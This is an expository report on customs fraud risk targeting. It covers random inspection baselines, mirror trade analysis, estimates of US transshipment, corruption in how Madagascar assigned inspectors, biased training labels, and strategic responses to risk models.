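Korea's drug seizures show why a baseline is useful. The volume of narcotics found in postal and express shipments was 2.2 times higher in 2024 than in 2021. WCO News attributes the increase partly to better targeting and partly to a surge in parcels, but seizures alone can't show how much each contributed. A random sample of parcels could help, though it would have to be very large if few parcels contain drugs.

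### Combining revenue with an unbiased estimate

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses separate audits to measure tax evasion and to collect unpaid tax. Each year it randomly selects about 15,000 returns for an almost line-by-line audit, and uses the results to estimate total underpayment. Its other audits target returns that look likely to owe more. Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes, using a method called Adaptive Bin Sampling:

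1. A model predicts the unpaid tax on each return.
2. The agency may set aside a few returns with the highest predictions for certain audit.
3. A formula gives every other return a weight that rises with its prediction.
4. The method groups returns with similar weights into bins. Bins with higher average weights get a higher chance of selection.
5. For each remaining audit, the method draws a bin at random according to these chances, then a return at random from that bin.

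One version of the formula is

weight = e^(α × predicted amount)

If two returns have predicted amounts of 1 and 3, the second gets 1.2 times the selection weight of the first when α is 0.1, and 7.4 times when α is 1. Raising α shifts selection from almost random toward the largest predicted amounts. The agency knows each return's chance of selection, so it can weight the audit results to estimate underpayment across all taxpayers. It can also set a minimum chance for every bin, which keeps any one audit from having an enormous weight in that estimate.

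The table compares two settings of this method with purely random and greedy selection. Bias is how far the estimates were off on average over 20 runs, and spread is their standard deviation, both as a percentage of the true value.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
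| Adaptive bins, higher revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and its estimates were almost exactly right on average. But any one estimate could be far off. The method's higher-revenue setting had a typical error, including both bias and spread, of about 31 percent, compared with about 19 percent for greedy selection. Its errors fall on both sides of the truth, so they tend to cancel over several years, whereas greedy selection's bias remains. An agency that wanted to know whether fraud had risen since last year might still need a separate random sample.

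Customs could use the same method as long as every shipment had some chance of inspection. Inspecting only the shipments with the top 5 percent of scores wouldn't meet that condition.

### Comparing exporters' and importers' records

A random sample can measure only the violations that officers find and record. This was a serious limitation in Gabon. *Going beyond analysis of internal data to support customs modernization* (Cariolle, Chalendard and colleagues, 2017) covers 88,705 import declarations from 2013 to 2015. Officers checked the documents or the goods for more than 90 percent of them but recorded violations in only 1.13 percent. The officers' corrections raised customs revenue by 0.17 percent. A random sample checked by the same officers in the same way would probably have produced a similarly low violation rate.

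The number of violations also fell from 570 in 2013 to 167 in 2015. Slides from FERDI/CERDI, two French research centers, ask whether controls had become less effective or importers more honest. Gabon's own records could not answer this, so the researchers turned to its trading partners' records, an approach known as mirror analysis. For each type of good, they calculated

trade gap = value the exporting country recorded − value Gabon recorded

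estimated lost revenue = trade gap × tax rate

Exporters usually have less reason than importers to understate values. Import values also include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, so if both sides report honestly, the export value minus the import value should be slightly negative.

For palm oil, the gap was $16.4 million, which implies about $4.3 million in lost tax at an average rate of 26 percent. Gabon taxed refined palm oil at about 41 percent and did not tax crude palm oil. In 2014, importers declared refined oil at $0.57 per kilogram and crude oil at $0.94, even though refining should add value. Officers had physically inspected every one of these shipments, but a physical inspection doesn't reveal the price.

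Champagne also looked suspicious. Importers declared it at about $4.50 per kilogram, and taxes came to 93 percent of the value. Officers checked more than 95 percent of champagne imports and judged every declaration compliant. Gabon's authorities sometimes let importers declare less than the true price as a legal tax break, and the customs database doesn't mark these cases. The low values could reflect fraud, the tax break or both.

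Trade gaps have many other innocent causes. Goods may pass through a third country, the two countries may use different tariff codes, or the exporting country may keep poor records. Cariolle and colleagues cite earlier work that allows a 15 percent margin of error and compares broad groups of goods. Their finding that gaps were larger for heavily taxed goods is more telling than the size of any one gap, because there is no obvious reason for shipping costs and clerical errors to rise with the tax rate.

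The researchers also used the gaps to evaluate customs officers. If the exporting country recorded $100, the importer declared $70 and officers raised the value to $85, they closed half the gap and scored 0.5. Gabon scored almost zero when every type of good counted equally, and 0.17 when goods counted in proportion to their import value and tax rate. Officers had therefore focused somewhat on the goods that mattered most for revenue. Sometimes they widened the gap, as in 2014, when they lowered the values of certain printed materials and added $435,000 to the gap for those goods.

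Mirror data can't be used to score a container at the port because they arrive too late and cover groups of goods that are too broad. Cariolle and colleagues recommend using them to choose which imports from two years earlier to audit. The data can also show where a risk score trained on officers' findings probably rates inaccurate declarations as low risk.

### Why estimates of US transshipment range from $40 billion to $303 billion

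Rogelberg reports a $112 billion gap between American and Chinese trade records in 2025, and suggests that tariff evasion may exceed the White House's estimates. The gap measures the value of the goods, so the lost duty would be smaller. Even if the whole gap were fraud, the loss would be about $26 billion at the 23 percent average tariff on Chinese goods that she cites, or $56 billion at the White House's figure of nearly 50 percent.

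The comparison can also miss transshipment. If Chinese cables go to Vietnam and then to the United States under a false origin, China may correctly record an export to Vietnam, and the American and Chinese records would then show no gap. Researchers have to follow trade through the third country, and they disagree about which trade to count. The White House's five estimates come from the bank Goldman Sachs, the president's Council of Economic Advisers, the Commerce Department, Exiger and Altana.

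| Estimate by | Billions of dollars a year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 40 | Rerouted trade, from a statistical model using 2023 data |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 60 | Rounded midpoint of a range from 34.2 to 89.6 |
| Exiger | 75 | Midpoint between 51.1 in flagged shipments and an upper bound of about 100 |
| Commerce Department | 109 | Fall in imports from China of goods that other countries supplied more of |
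| Altana | 303 | Goods that moved between facilities along suspect routes |

The Council's range depends heavily on the definition used. The Council looks for goods that faced the 2018 tariffs and then showed a suspicious shift in trade. China sold relatively less of them to the United States and more to a third country, which in turn sold more to the United States. Suppose cables fit this pattern in Vietnam, which buys $500 million of them from China and sells $400 million to the United States, up from $300 million before the tariffs. The Council's broad method would count the full $400 million. The narrower method would count only about $100 million, if total American cable imports stayed the same.

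The Commerce Department's $109 billion includes legal changes of supplier. If an American company switched from Chinese cables to Mexican ones, the lost Chinese sales would count toward that total. Altana's figure may include goods that factories in the third country really transformed, which would make their declared origin legal.

The Commerce Department also made a stricter estimate. It counted goods only if the same region of a third country imported a product from China and exported a product with the same eight-digit code to the United States in the same quarter. The total for Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025 was $67 billion, with $28 billion in lost duty. That $67 billion is still almost twice the Council's narrower estimate of $34.2 billion for that year, although the Council included more countries. The Council considered only goods covered by the 2018 tariffs, which may explain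 some of the difference. But matching by region and quarter doesn't prove that the same goods came in and went out.

The five estimates, which the White House argues converge on a serious problem, support looking harder at certain goods and routes. They can't establish how much fraud there is, because the highest is more than seven times the lowest and several include an unknown amount of legal trade.

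A random sample could provide a better estimate. If CBP investigated 1,000 randomly chosen entries from Vietnam and found 80 false origin claims, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of false claims would be about 6.3 to 9.7 percent. The investigations would be expensive because they would require factory and supplier records. Officials would also have to apply the same definition of origin to every entry.

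### Objections to random inspection

Random inspections bring in less money than targeted ones. *The impact of risk management on revenue protection*, a study of 2019 Jordan Customs data, found that random selection and tariff codes were the only targeting criteria without a significant positive association with revenue protection. This is unsurprising because agencies use random selection to measure fraud rather than to target it. A fair assessment of random inspections would also count the value of what the agency learns from them.

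The cost of random inspections can be small if they replace only an agency's least promising targeted ones. Suppose 10,000 targeted inspections recover $10 million, and the 500 with the lowest scores recover $300 each. If 500 random inspections recover $100 each, replacing those 500 costs the agency $100,000, or 1 percent of the total. Better targeting may bring in more than that, as it did in the simulation of country T.

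Random inspections also delay honest traders. At a fraud rate of 2 percent, about 98 out of 100 random inspections stop a shipment with nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues point out that taxpayers may see an audit that finds nothing as unfair, and that such audits can reduce future compliance. But targeted checks burden honest people too. In the IRS test, more than a third of the audits chosen by greedy selection found less than $200.

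Random selection at least spreads the burden across importers. If an agency inspects one shipment in 1,000 at random, an importer with 50 shipments a year has about a 5 percent chance of facing a random inspection that year. A mistaken risk score can lead the agency to stop the same importer's containers repeatedly.

Agencies can avoid much of the delay by reviewing documents after they release the goods, as CBP does to estimate lost revenue. This works for many pricing and classification errors but not for hidden goods, so an agency that wants to know how common hidden goods are will have to delay some honest shipments.

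## When an inspector's finding is not the truth about a shipment

Random inspections show how often officers record violations, which can be less often than violations occur. At Madagascar's main port, some inspectors appear to have treated high-risk declarations leniently in return for bribes, while collecting more tax per declaration than their colleagues. When researchers gave Madagascar's inspectors better information, the inspectors recorded more fraud, but they used the information less when more money was at stake.

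### From a violation to a label

A violation exists if the declaration breaks the law. An officer finds it by recognizing the evidence, and records it by entering it in the agency's database. A model learns only from the record. Leaving aside false accusations,

recorded frauds = actual frauds × share found × share of found frauds recorded

Suppose importers undervalue 100 containers of cables, and officers recognize 60 percent of the frauds and record 75 percent of those. The database will show 45 frauds and 55 clean containers. Officers missed the fraud in 40 of the 55 and knowingly cleared the other 15.

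Honest officers miss fraud when they lack evidence of it, such as when a false invoice supports a false price. Experience with similar goods may help them detect it. *Using Internal and External Sources of Information to Reduce Customs Evasion*, a working paper on developing countries, finds smaller gaps between trading partners' records for products that a country imports more often. It attributes this to officers learning from similar declarations. If that is right, labels are more reliable for common goods than for unusual ones.

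Sometimes the officer and the importer simply disagree. Two tariff codes may both seem to fit a cable assembly, and the "correct" one depends on a ruling. In *Containing Tariff Evasion*, Anne, Chalendard and colleagues (2023) measured how common such differences are by using container numbers to match French export records with Madagascar's import records for 7,461 containers from 2014 to 2016. The two sides listed different products for about half the containers, but the difference lowered the tariff bill for only 19 percent of all containers. It left the bill unchanged for 16 percent and raised it for 15 percent.

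In a deliberate false clearance, the officer knows or suspects that the declaration is false and lets the shipment through, usually for a bribe. Officers can also accuse honest traders, either to extort money or to look productive. Three of the Madagascar researchers warn in the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* that inspectors can raise their fraud findings by targeting traders without political connections.

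Inspecting every shipment perfectly, payment records included, would end missed fraud, but not disputes over tariff codes or deliberate false clearance.

### How little inspectors corrected

The matched containers provide an outside check on Madagascar's inspectors. If importers had reported their goods as the French exporters did, tariff revenue would have been 24 percent higher. Inspectors changed the declared value of only 3.7 percent of the containers, and these changes recovered 1.8 percent of the missing tariffs. They also did little to single out the worst cases. After Anne and colleagues allowed for other differences between containers, those with a 10 percent larger gap in value had upward corrections only about 0.08 percent larger.

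Some of these gaps are innocent, as in Gabon. The comparison also misses fraud when the exporter and importer agree to understate the price, and it can't show whether inspectors overlooked the evasion or deliberately ignored it.

### How assignments exposed corruption

Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, found evidence of deliberate false clearance in the way declarations reached inspectors. They studied the port of Toamasina, where about 16 inspectors handle most of Madagascar's customs revenue. The computer system is supposed to give each new declaration to the available inspector with the fewest pending cases. Faster inspectors get more work, but it shouldn't matter which broker filed the declaration. An inspector who handles 6 percent of all declarations should therefore handle about 6 percent of each broker's. The researchers calculated

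excess share = inspector's share of a broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations

If the same inspector handles 20 percent of one broker's declarations, the excess is 14 percentage points. Small excesses arise by chance, so the researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times and flagged only the inspector-broker pairs that chance could not plausibly explain. In an average half-year they flagged 23 of 690 pairs. From January 2015 to November 2017, the flagged pairs accounted for 4,661 of 45,058 declarations, or 10.3 percent.

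The researchers suspect that brokers bribed computer staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted, though they never observed a payment. They found no excess pairings among declarations that owed no tax, which supports their suspicion because a friendly inspector would have been of little use there.

The flagged declarations were riskier than the others:

| | Other declarations | Flagged declarations |
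|---|---|---|
| Average risk score, from 1 to 9 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Average tax rate | 30% | 36% |
| Share with more than $20,000 in potential tax | 26% | 50% |
| Share in which inspectors recorded fraud | 8% | 13% |

Declarations as risky as the flagged ones should produce more findings, so the last row does not show that inspectors were tougher on them. When Chalendard and colleagues compared declarations with similar risk scores, tax rates, goods and origins, and allowed for differences between individual inspectors and brokers, the pattern reversed. Each additional 10 points of excess share lowered the chance of a fraud finding by about 2.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 4.7). Inspectors also cleared these declarations about 20 percent faster and made smaller corrections to the tax.

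In the published version of their paper, Chalendard and colleagues (2023) still estimate that the scheme cost the port about 3 percent of the taxes it collected, or $2.3 million per half-year. The estimate is rough because it relies on the prices that exporting countries reported as a guide to what importers should have declared. It also leaves out any bribes paid to inspectors whom the system had assigned at random.

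### What happened when an outside company assigned inspectors

After seeing early results, the head of customs suspended the chief of the computer department and removed or disciplined several inspectors. On November 18, 2017, GasyNet began using its own software to assign inspectors. GasyNet is a public-private partnership that analyzes risk for Madagascar's customs service. The excess pairings then almost disappeared, which is strong evidence that manipulation had caused them.

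About four months later they returned. Computer staff had learned to briefly switch off the automatic notice that GasyNet received when a broker filed a declaration, so GasyNet never assigned the declarations filed during those periods. Over the year, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2 percent, bypassed random assignment this way. Their average tax rate was about 9 points higher than that of the declarations GasyNet did assign, and they tended to go to inspectors whom the same brokers had favored before. Some probably came from honest brokers who happened to file while the notice was off.

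The estimated loss during this period was 2.6 percent of taxes collected, nearly as much as before the reform. Customs eventually stopped the manipulation with better computer systems.

### Why the most corrupt inspectors looked like the best

Inspectors in the scheme collected more tax per declaration than other inspectors because they got more of the valuable declarations. Suppose two inspectors each handle 100 declarations, and large ones owe $30,000 each while small ones owe $4,000. If both inspectors collect all the tax owed, the one with more large declarations will collect more per declaration.

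| | Honest inspector | Corrupt inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Large declarations | 25 | 50 |
| Small declarations | 75 | 50 |
| Share of tax collected on large declarations | 100% | 70% |
| Tax collected per declaration | $10,500 | $12,500 |
| Tax lost | $0 | $450,000 |

The corrupt inspector collects 19 percent more while giving away $450,000. In Toamasina, the inspector with the largest losses in a half-year collected an average of $6.5 million, compared with $4.8 million for all inspectors, and lost about $677,000. The two inspectors with the largest losses accounted for 55 percent of total losses.

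A fair comparison of inspectors would use declarations with similar amounts at stake. Among declarations with more than $20,000 in potential tax, inspectors with more excess pairings collected substantially less. A developer who trusts the labels of the inspectors who collect the most could be misled in the same way, since those inspectors may have been given declarations with more at stake. Uneven assignment would also bias the comparison of strict and lenient officers, which depends on each officer getting a similar mix of cases.

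### Whether better information changes what inspectors record

If inspectors miss fraud because they lack evidence, giving them evidence should help them find it. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) tested this at eight of Madagascar's seaports.

The researchers first studied valuation advice, a detailed report from GasyNet on what the goods in a declaration should cost. Their data covered about 104,000 declarations from January 2016 to mid-October 2018, roughly 5 percent of which came with advice. GasyNet picked the most suspicious declarations, so simply comparing declarations with and without advice would attribute to the advice some fraud that inspectors might have found anyway. The researchers instead used changes in how often GasyNet advised on declarations with a given risk score at a given port. This is a reasonable way to isolate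 the advice's effect, but it fails if something else that affected inspectors' findings changed at the same time.

They then ran a randomized trial on high-risk declarations from October 2018 to February 2019. Some declarations received detailed comments from the customs service's risk analysts, and others carried a notice that officials would later review how the inspector had handled them. Among declarations without valuation advice, 992 received comments, 196 carried the notice and 4,733 served as controls.

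The table shows the estimated effects, with approximate 95 percent confidence intervals. The results for comments and monitoring cover only declarations without valuation advice.

| | Scans, percentage points | Recorded fraud, percentage points | Tax collected, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation advice | 13.2 (0.3 to 26.1) | 21.7 (6.6 to 36.8) | 5.2 (2.5 to 7.9) |
| Detailed comments | 10.6 (5.9 to 15.3) | 3.1 (1.1 to 5.1) | 1.0 (0.4 to 1.6) |
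| Notice of monitoring | 9.5 (1.3 to 17.7) | 0.2 (−2.5 to 2.9) | 0.3 (−0.3 to 0.9) |

Comments roughly doubled recorded fraud, from a base of 3.2 percent. Specific information seems to explain the increase. Comments that gave a price or weight, or cited an earlier shipment, raised recorded fraud by 4.7 percentage points, while vaguer ones had no effect. The results for comments are of borderline statistical significance once the researchers correct for testing several outcomes. Another 123 declarations received both comments and valuation advice, too few to show whether comments add anything to the advice.

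The evidence on monitoring is weaker. After the same correction, the increase in scans could be due to chance, and the monitored declarations happened to be somewhat riskier than the controls. The interval for recorded fraud also includes an effect almost as large as that of comments. The notice included no threat of a penalty, and the trial took place during an election, soon after strikes, when inspectors may have expected their bosses to be replaced. The trial therefore doesn't show that monitoring backed by real sanctions would fail.

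Even with valuation advice, inspectors rarely raised declared values as much as the evidence suggested. Importers had declared values averaging 37 percent below the advised ones. When importers declared about half the advised value, inspectors raised it by about 22 percent if the potential tax was small, but by only 10 percent if it exceeded $10,000. Comments also seemed to raise revenue less on larger declarations. Chalendard and colleagues see this as a sign of corruption, since larger declarations leave more room for bribes. The pattern fits that explanation, but the differences in tax collected are not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

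More recorded fraud could also mean more extortion. The researchers interviewed traders before and after the trial and heard only a few complaints of extortion, but they could not measure it.

### What a model would learn from these records

Neither of these studies trained a model, so their consequences for machine learning are an inference. Suppose inspectors treat two brokers differently:

| | Broker A | Broker B |
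|---|---|---|
| True fraud rate | 10% | 30% |
| Share of frauds recorded | 80% | 20% |
| Fraud rate in the records | 8% | 6% |

A model trained on these records would rate B as the safer broker. Both DATE and Laporte's scores use a broker's or freight agent's past record, so the error could enter them directly. More inspections by the same officers would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong rating. Testing the model on the same records wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that correctly gave B's shipments a 30 percent chance of fraud would appear to overestimate it fivefold.

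The distortion in Toamasina was milder. Inspectors recorded fraud more often in flagged declarations than in others, so a model would probably still rate the flagged ones as riskier than average. But it would underestimate their risk and be trained to treat some of the riskiest shipments as clean. Its errors would be greatest for the few brokers at the center of the scheme, since five of them accounted for more than 70 percent of the losses in a typical half-year.

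The trial of risk comments assigned comments to declarations at random, so the true fraud rate should have been about the same with and without them. Yet the recorded rate was about twice as high with comments. A model that used comments as a sign of risk would count the inspectors' extra effort as extra fraud.

A risk score could have the same effect. If a high score makes officers search harder, they will find more fraud, and the new labels will seem to confirm the score. This feedback loop could continue even if officers inspected every shipment, as long as they searched the high-scoring ones more carefully.

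### Second inspections, blind rechecks and audits

A second inspection can correct the first only if the second officer is independent. There is some evidence for this from Toamasina, where the port manager reassigned about 6 percent of declarations to a different inspector. When a declaration was moved away from an inspector with an excess pairing, the new inspector tended to record more fraud and add more tax. Neither increased when a declaration was moved to an inspector with an excess pairing. But the manager did not choose these declarations at random, and overall the reassignments made the excess pairings worse. An agency that wants honest second opinions should not let local officials choose the second officer.

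In a blind recheck, the second officer doesn't know what the first one found. The agency can then estimate how much fraud both missed. Suppose two officers check the same 1,000 shipments. One finds 40 frauds, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The first officer caught 20 of the second's 50, or 40 percent. If that officer caught 40 percent of all fraud, then

estimated frauds = 40 / 0.4 = 100

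Together the officers found 70 frauds, so about 30 remain. This estimate is too low if both officers miss the same frauds, either because those frauds are hard for anyone to see or because both officers take bribes from the same broker. Rechecks must include shipments that the first officer cleared, since some of those clearances may be false. To limit the cost, an agency could recheck a small random sample of shipments and a larger share of those from suspicious pairings.

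Audits after release are better at catching undervaluation than hidden goods, and they can concentrate on a few companies. In the matched French trade, five importers accounted for 75 percent of the lost tariffs. But auditors can take bribes too, and the prospect of an audit will not deter inspectors who expect no punishment. Only 6 percent of Madagascar's inspectors believed that customs penalized unethical behavior.

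Some checks need no inspection. GasyNet identified the withheld declarations by comparing its own list each day with the list of goods that had cleared customs. Any agency that assigns inspectors at random can search its existing records for pairings that occur more often than chance would predict. Deleting the suspicious labels this reveals would remove many of the riskiest shipments from the training data, along with some honest ones. Rechecking a sample of them instead would preserve useful information for training.

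Disputed values need different treatment, because even careful estimates of a price can differ. For a small group of declarations in the Madagascar trial, the researchers compared prices from GasyNet, the risk analysts, other importers and exporting countries. Most correlations between these prices were below 0.5. An agency can at least store the importer's original value, the officer's correction and any later ruling separately, so that a model doesn't treat an unresolved price dispute as proven fraud.

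## How importers and smugglers respond to targeting

In 1990 the Philippines extended inspections to small shipments from nine countries. Importers then sent fewer small shipments and moved more goods through duty-free zones, and total duty avoidance may not have fallen. This is strategic adaptation, a change in traders' behavior in response to how inspections are targeted. It can make a risk score unreliable even if inspectors recorded every past result correctly.

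### When a product's main source changes

Strategic adaptation is one kind of concept drift, which covers any change in trade or fraud patterns, and it can be hard to tell apart from other kinds. Kim and colleagues give a change in the countries that supply a product as a typical example of drift. Suppose the United States raises its tariff on Chinese cables, and over two years Vietnam replaces China as the main supplier. A model trained on the old trade will probably do badly on the new trade, but the customs agency's best response depends on why the source changed.

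| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Factories in Vietnam now make the cables | New machinery and workers, and imports of wire and connectors instead of finished cables |
| Legal avoidance | Companies do just enough work in Vietnam to change the legal origin | Production records, and a ruling that the work is a substantial transformation |
| Fraud | Finished Chinese cables enter under a false claim of Vietnamese origin | The same goods entering and leaving Vietnam, without enough local production to explain the exports |

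The agency can retrain its model on the new trade if production has moved, but if dishonest traders are moving to whichever route has low scores, they may move again after it does.

Each of the three explanations could apply even without targeting. A higher tariff on Chinese goods gives importers a reason to misstate origin even if customs inspects at random. To show that targeting caused a shift, researchers need a case in which inspections changed for some traders but not for similar ones, while tariffs stayed the same.

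### How much of Vietnam's export growth was rerouting

The White House report on transshipment shows China's share of American imports falling after 2018 as the combined share of more than 40 other countries rose. It acknowledges that some of this shift reflects legitimate changes in production, investment and sourcing. Fortune reported that it was unclear how much of the shift was illicit.

Vietnam offers the most detailed evidence. Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, in *Exports in Disguise?*, developed the method of matching goods by region, quarter and product code that the Commerce Department later adapted for its $67 billion estimate. For each product in each Vietnamese province, they calculated

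rerouted share = the smaller of (imports from China, exports to the US) / exports to the US

If a province imports $6 million of one type of cable from China and exports $10 million to the United States, the rerouted share is 60 percent.

Vietnam's annual exports to the United States grew by $52.8 billion from 2018 to 2021. Iyoha and colleagues attribute 8.8 percent of that growth to rerouting, 39.8 percent to value added in Vietnam, 20.4 percent to inputs from China, and 31 percent to inputs from other countries. The rerouting share would have been 21.1 percent if they had matched goods across the whole country, which picks up more unrelated imports and exports. The method made a bigger difference in an earlier version of the study, where they classed 16.5 percent of exports as rerouted when they matched products nationally, but only 1.7 percent when the same firm had to import and export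 the goods.

The provincial measure misses goods that cross a provincial border or sit in a warehouse for more than a quarter, and it can count some local production as rerouting. It also does not show what origin the American importer declared. Much of what it counts had little to do with the new tariffs. The average tariff increase, 12.5 percentage points, raised the rerouted share by 1.74 points, compared with an average share of 12.2 percent in 2018.

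Timing can help distinguish Chinese goods rerouted through another country from production that has moved there, since building a factory takes longer than relabeling goods. *Just passing through?* (Zou and Gong, 2026) compared exporters in Vietnam whose products faced large American tariffs if made in China with exporters whose products faced smaller ones. Among the more exposed firms, trade in finished Chinese goods rose as soon as the first tariffs took effect, in the third quarter of 2018. Their imports of these goods from China grew by 29 percent and their exports of matching goods to the United States by 35 percent, relative to less exposed firms.

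Signs of real processing appeared only after May 2019, when the United States raised its tariff on the largest group of Chinese goods from 10 to 25 percent. By the third quarter, imports of Chinese parts had risen by 66 percent and exports of related finished goods by 98 percent. The more exposed firms also bought about 48 percent more parts and materials from suppliers in Vietnam. But much of that increase was Chinese inputs that the suppliers had imported, so buying locally is weak evidence that production has moved.

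Zou and Gong studied 1,360 firms that already exported to the United States in 2017. Their sample leaves out newly established firms, which Iyoha and colleagues found accounted for nearly all the rerouting caused by the tariffs.

### A simple inspection game

Economists often study deterrence as a game between an inspector and someone who may cheat. Suppose an importer owes a duty of 20 on a shipment. If caught cheating, the importer pays the duty plus a fine of 40. An inspection costs customs 3 and always finds any fraud. The table shows what each side pays or receives.

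| | Customs inspects | Customs does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Importer is honest | Importer pays 20, customs keeps 17 | Importer pays 20, customs keeps 20 |
| Importer cheats | Importer pays 60, customs keeps 57 | Importer pays 0, customs keeps 0 |

If customs always inspected, nobody would cheat and the inspections would be wasted. If it never inspected, everyone would cheat. The game settles down only when neither side can gain by changing its behavior, which requires both to be unpredictable. An honest importer pays 20. A cheat pays 60 if inspected and nothing otherwise, so the importer is indifferent when the chance of inspection is

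20 / (20 + 40) = 1/3

Customs spends 3 on an inspection and gains 60 if the shipment is fraudulent. It is indifferent when the share of fraudulent shipments is

3 / (20 + 40) = 5 percent

Customs therefore inspects a third of shipments and finds fraud in 5 percent of those it inspects. That hit rate depends on the cost of an inspection and the money at stake, as the next table shows.

| Change to the game | Inspection rate | Fraud rate and hit rate |
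|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 5% |
| An inspection costs 6 instead of 3 | 33.3% | 10% |
| The fine is 80 instead of 40 | 20% | 3% |
| The duty is 50 instead of 20 | 55.6% | 3.3% |

When inspections become more expensive, the hit rate doubles because there is twice as much fraud, not because officers have become better at finding it. If customs could convince importers that it would always inspect 34 percent of shipments, cheating would no longer be profitable and the hit rate would drop to zero. A higher hit rate can therefore be a sign of weaker deterrence.

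This can mislead an agency that retrains its score. Suppose there are two groups of importers, A and B, and cheating costs those in group B an extra 5 because false documents are harder to get for their goods. A 25 percent chance of inspection makes group B indifferent between cheating and complying, while group A needs 33.3 percent. If customs inspects each group at its own rate, both will have a fraud rate of 5 percent. A model trained on the results would rate the groups as equally risky, even though their fraud rates match only because customs inspects group A more often. If customs then inspected 29 percent of each group, cheating would be profitable for everyone in group A.

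If inspectors checked every shipment perfectly, cheating would always cost 40 more than honesty, and this game would end. But shipments that never reach an inspector would be unaffected.

### Where the game's assumptions fail

Importers rarely know their chance of inspection. A company with 500 shipments a year can estimate it from experience, but a company with two can't. Deterrence depends on the chance an importer believes it faces. An importer that thinks customs inspects 25 percent of shipments will cheat, even if the actual figure is 34 percent.

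The game also assumes that importers care only about money. At an inspection rate of 2 percent, the fine would have to be 49 times the duty to deter such importers. Yet CBP found from random samples that more than 96 percent of American imports were materially compliant from fiscal year 2010 to 2012, when it scanned only a few percent of sea containers. Something besides inspections must keep most importers honest, such as audits, the fear of losing customers, or a dislike of cheating. Deterrence also has little effect on importers who break the rules by mistake.

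Importers also differ in how much they can lose. An established company might lose its reputation as well as paying the fine, whereas a shell company with no assets may never pay. If a shell company pays, on average, only 5 of a fine of 40, deterring it takes an inspection rate of 20 / 25, or 80 percent. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that when everyone faces the same chance of a check, it is usually best to deter those with the most to lose and tolerate some cheating by the rest. Remaining fraud therefore does not prove that inspections have failed.

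Corrupt officers change importers' and smugglers' incentives the most. If an importer caught cheating can pay a bribe of 15 instead of 60 in duty and fines, cheating costs less than honesty even when customs inspects everything. Kim and Tajima (2023), in *Smuggling and Border Enforcement*, argue that patrols and fences reduce smuggling only if smugglers can't collude with officials at the legal crossings. Where they can, more enforcement between the crossings just moves the smuggled goods to the legal crossings.

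### Strategic classification

In the inspection game, importers only choose whether to cheat. A risk score gives them more options because it depends on many pieces of information that they might change. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) study this problem. In their model, a designer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person can then change the information the rule uses, and does so if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The designer wants to judge people correctly by their original information.

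Their example is a school that admits students by the number of books their parents own, which predicts success in school. Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, and admission is worth the price of just under 20 books to each family. With a cutoff of 100, a family with 81 books will buy 19 more. The school can fix this by raising the cutoff to 120, because only families that started with more than 100 books will then find it worthwhile to buy enough to qualify. But some of those families now have to buy books they don't need. A customs agency that tightened its rules to allow for cheating could likewise make extra work for honest importers.

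Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change has a simple form, as it does with books. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little. For more complicated costs, they proved that finding even an approximately optimal rule can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to rules that only have to be better than very similar rules.

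In this model the designer can't check whether anyone's information is true, so it can only respond to an easily faked feature by relying on it less. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add audits. In their example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent some assets at a cost of 0.2, and getting caught costs another 2. If the lender checks 5 percent of asset claims, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If it checks 40 percent, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. The lender can then keep using asset claims to predict who will repay.

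### Performative prediction

Customs usually can't list everything an importer might change or what each change would cost. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Strategic classification is a special case of this broader theory, which needs only an assumption about how much the data change when the model changes, not a model of people's motives. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this as the main difference between the two approaches.

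The theory helps explain what happens when an agency keeps retraining. Suppose 30 percent of a group's shipments are fraudulent when customs ignores the group, and each point of predicted risk leads to enough inspections to cut fraud by half a point:

fraud rate = 30 − 0.5 × predicted rate

The first model predicts a fraud rate of 30 percent, and the extra inspections cut fraud to 15 percent. The next model predicts 15 percent, so inspections fall and fraud rises to 22.5 percent. The predictions settle at 20 percent, where the predicted rate matches the fraud rate that results from using the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. If each point of predicted risk cut fraud by a full point instead of half a point, the fraud rate would alternate between 0 and 30 percent. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the measure of error has a suitable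 shape and the data don't respond too strongly to the model's predictions.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the model with the smallest error once people have reacted. Minimizing error also doesn't necessarily minimize fraud. In the example, customs could cut fraud to 10 percent by treating the group as though its fraud rate were 40 percent, even though that would be a poor prediction.

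The theory fits customs imperfectly. It assumes that the same model always produces the same behavior, but traders learn from experience. It also assumes that small changes to a model have small effects, which may not hold if a small change moves many importers across a cutoff. Its basic form further assumes that the agency sees the outcome of every shipment, including those it didn't inspect.

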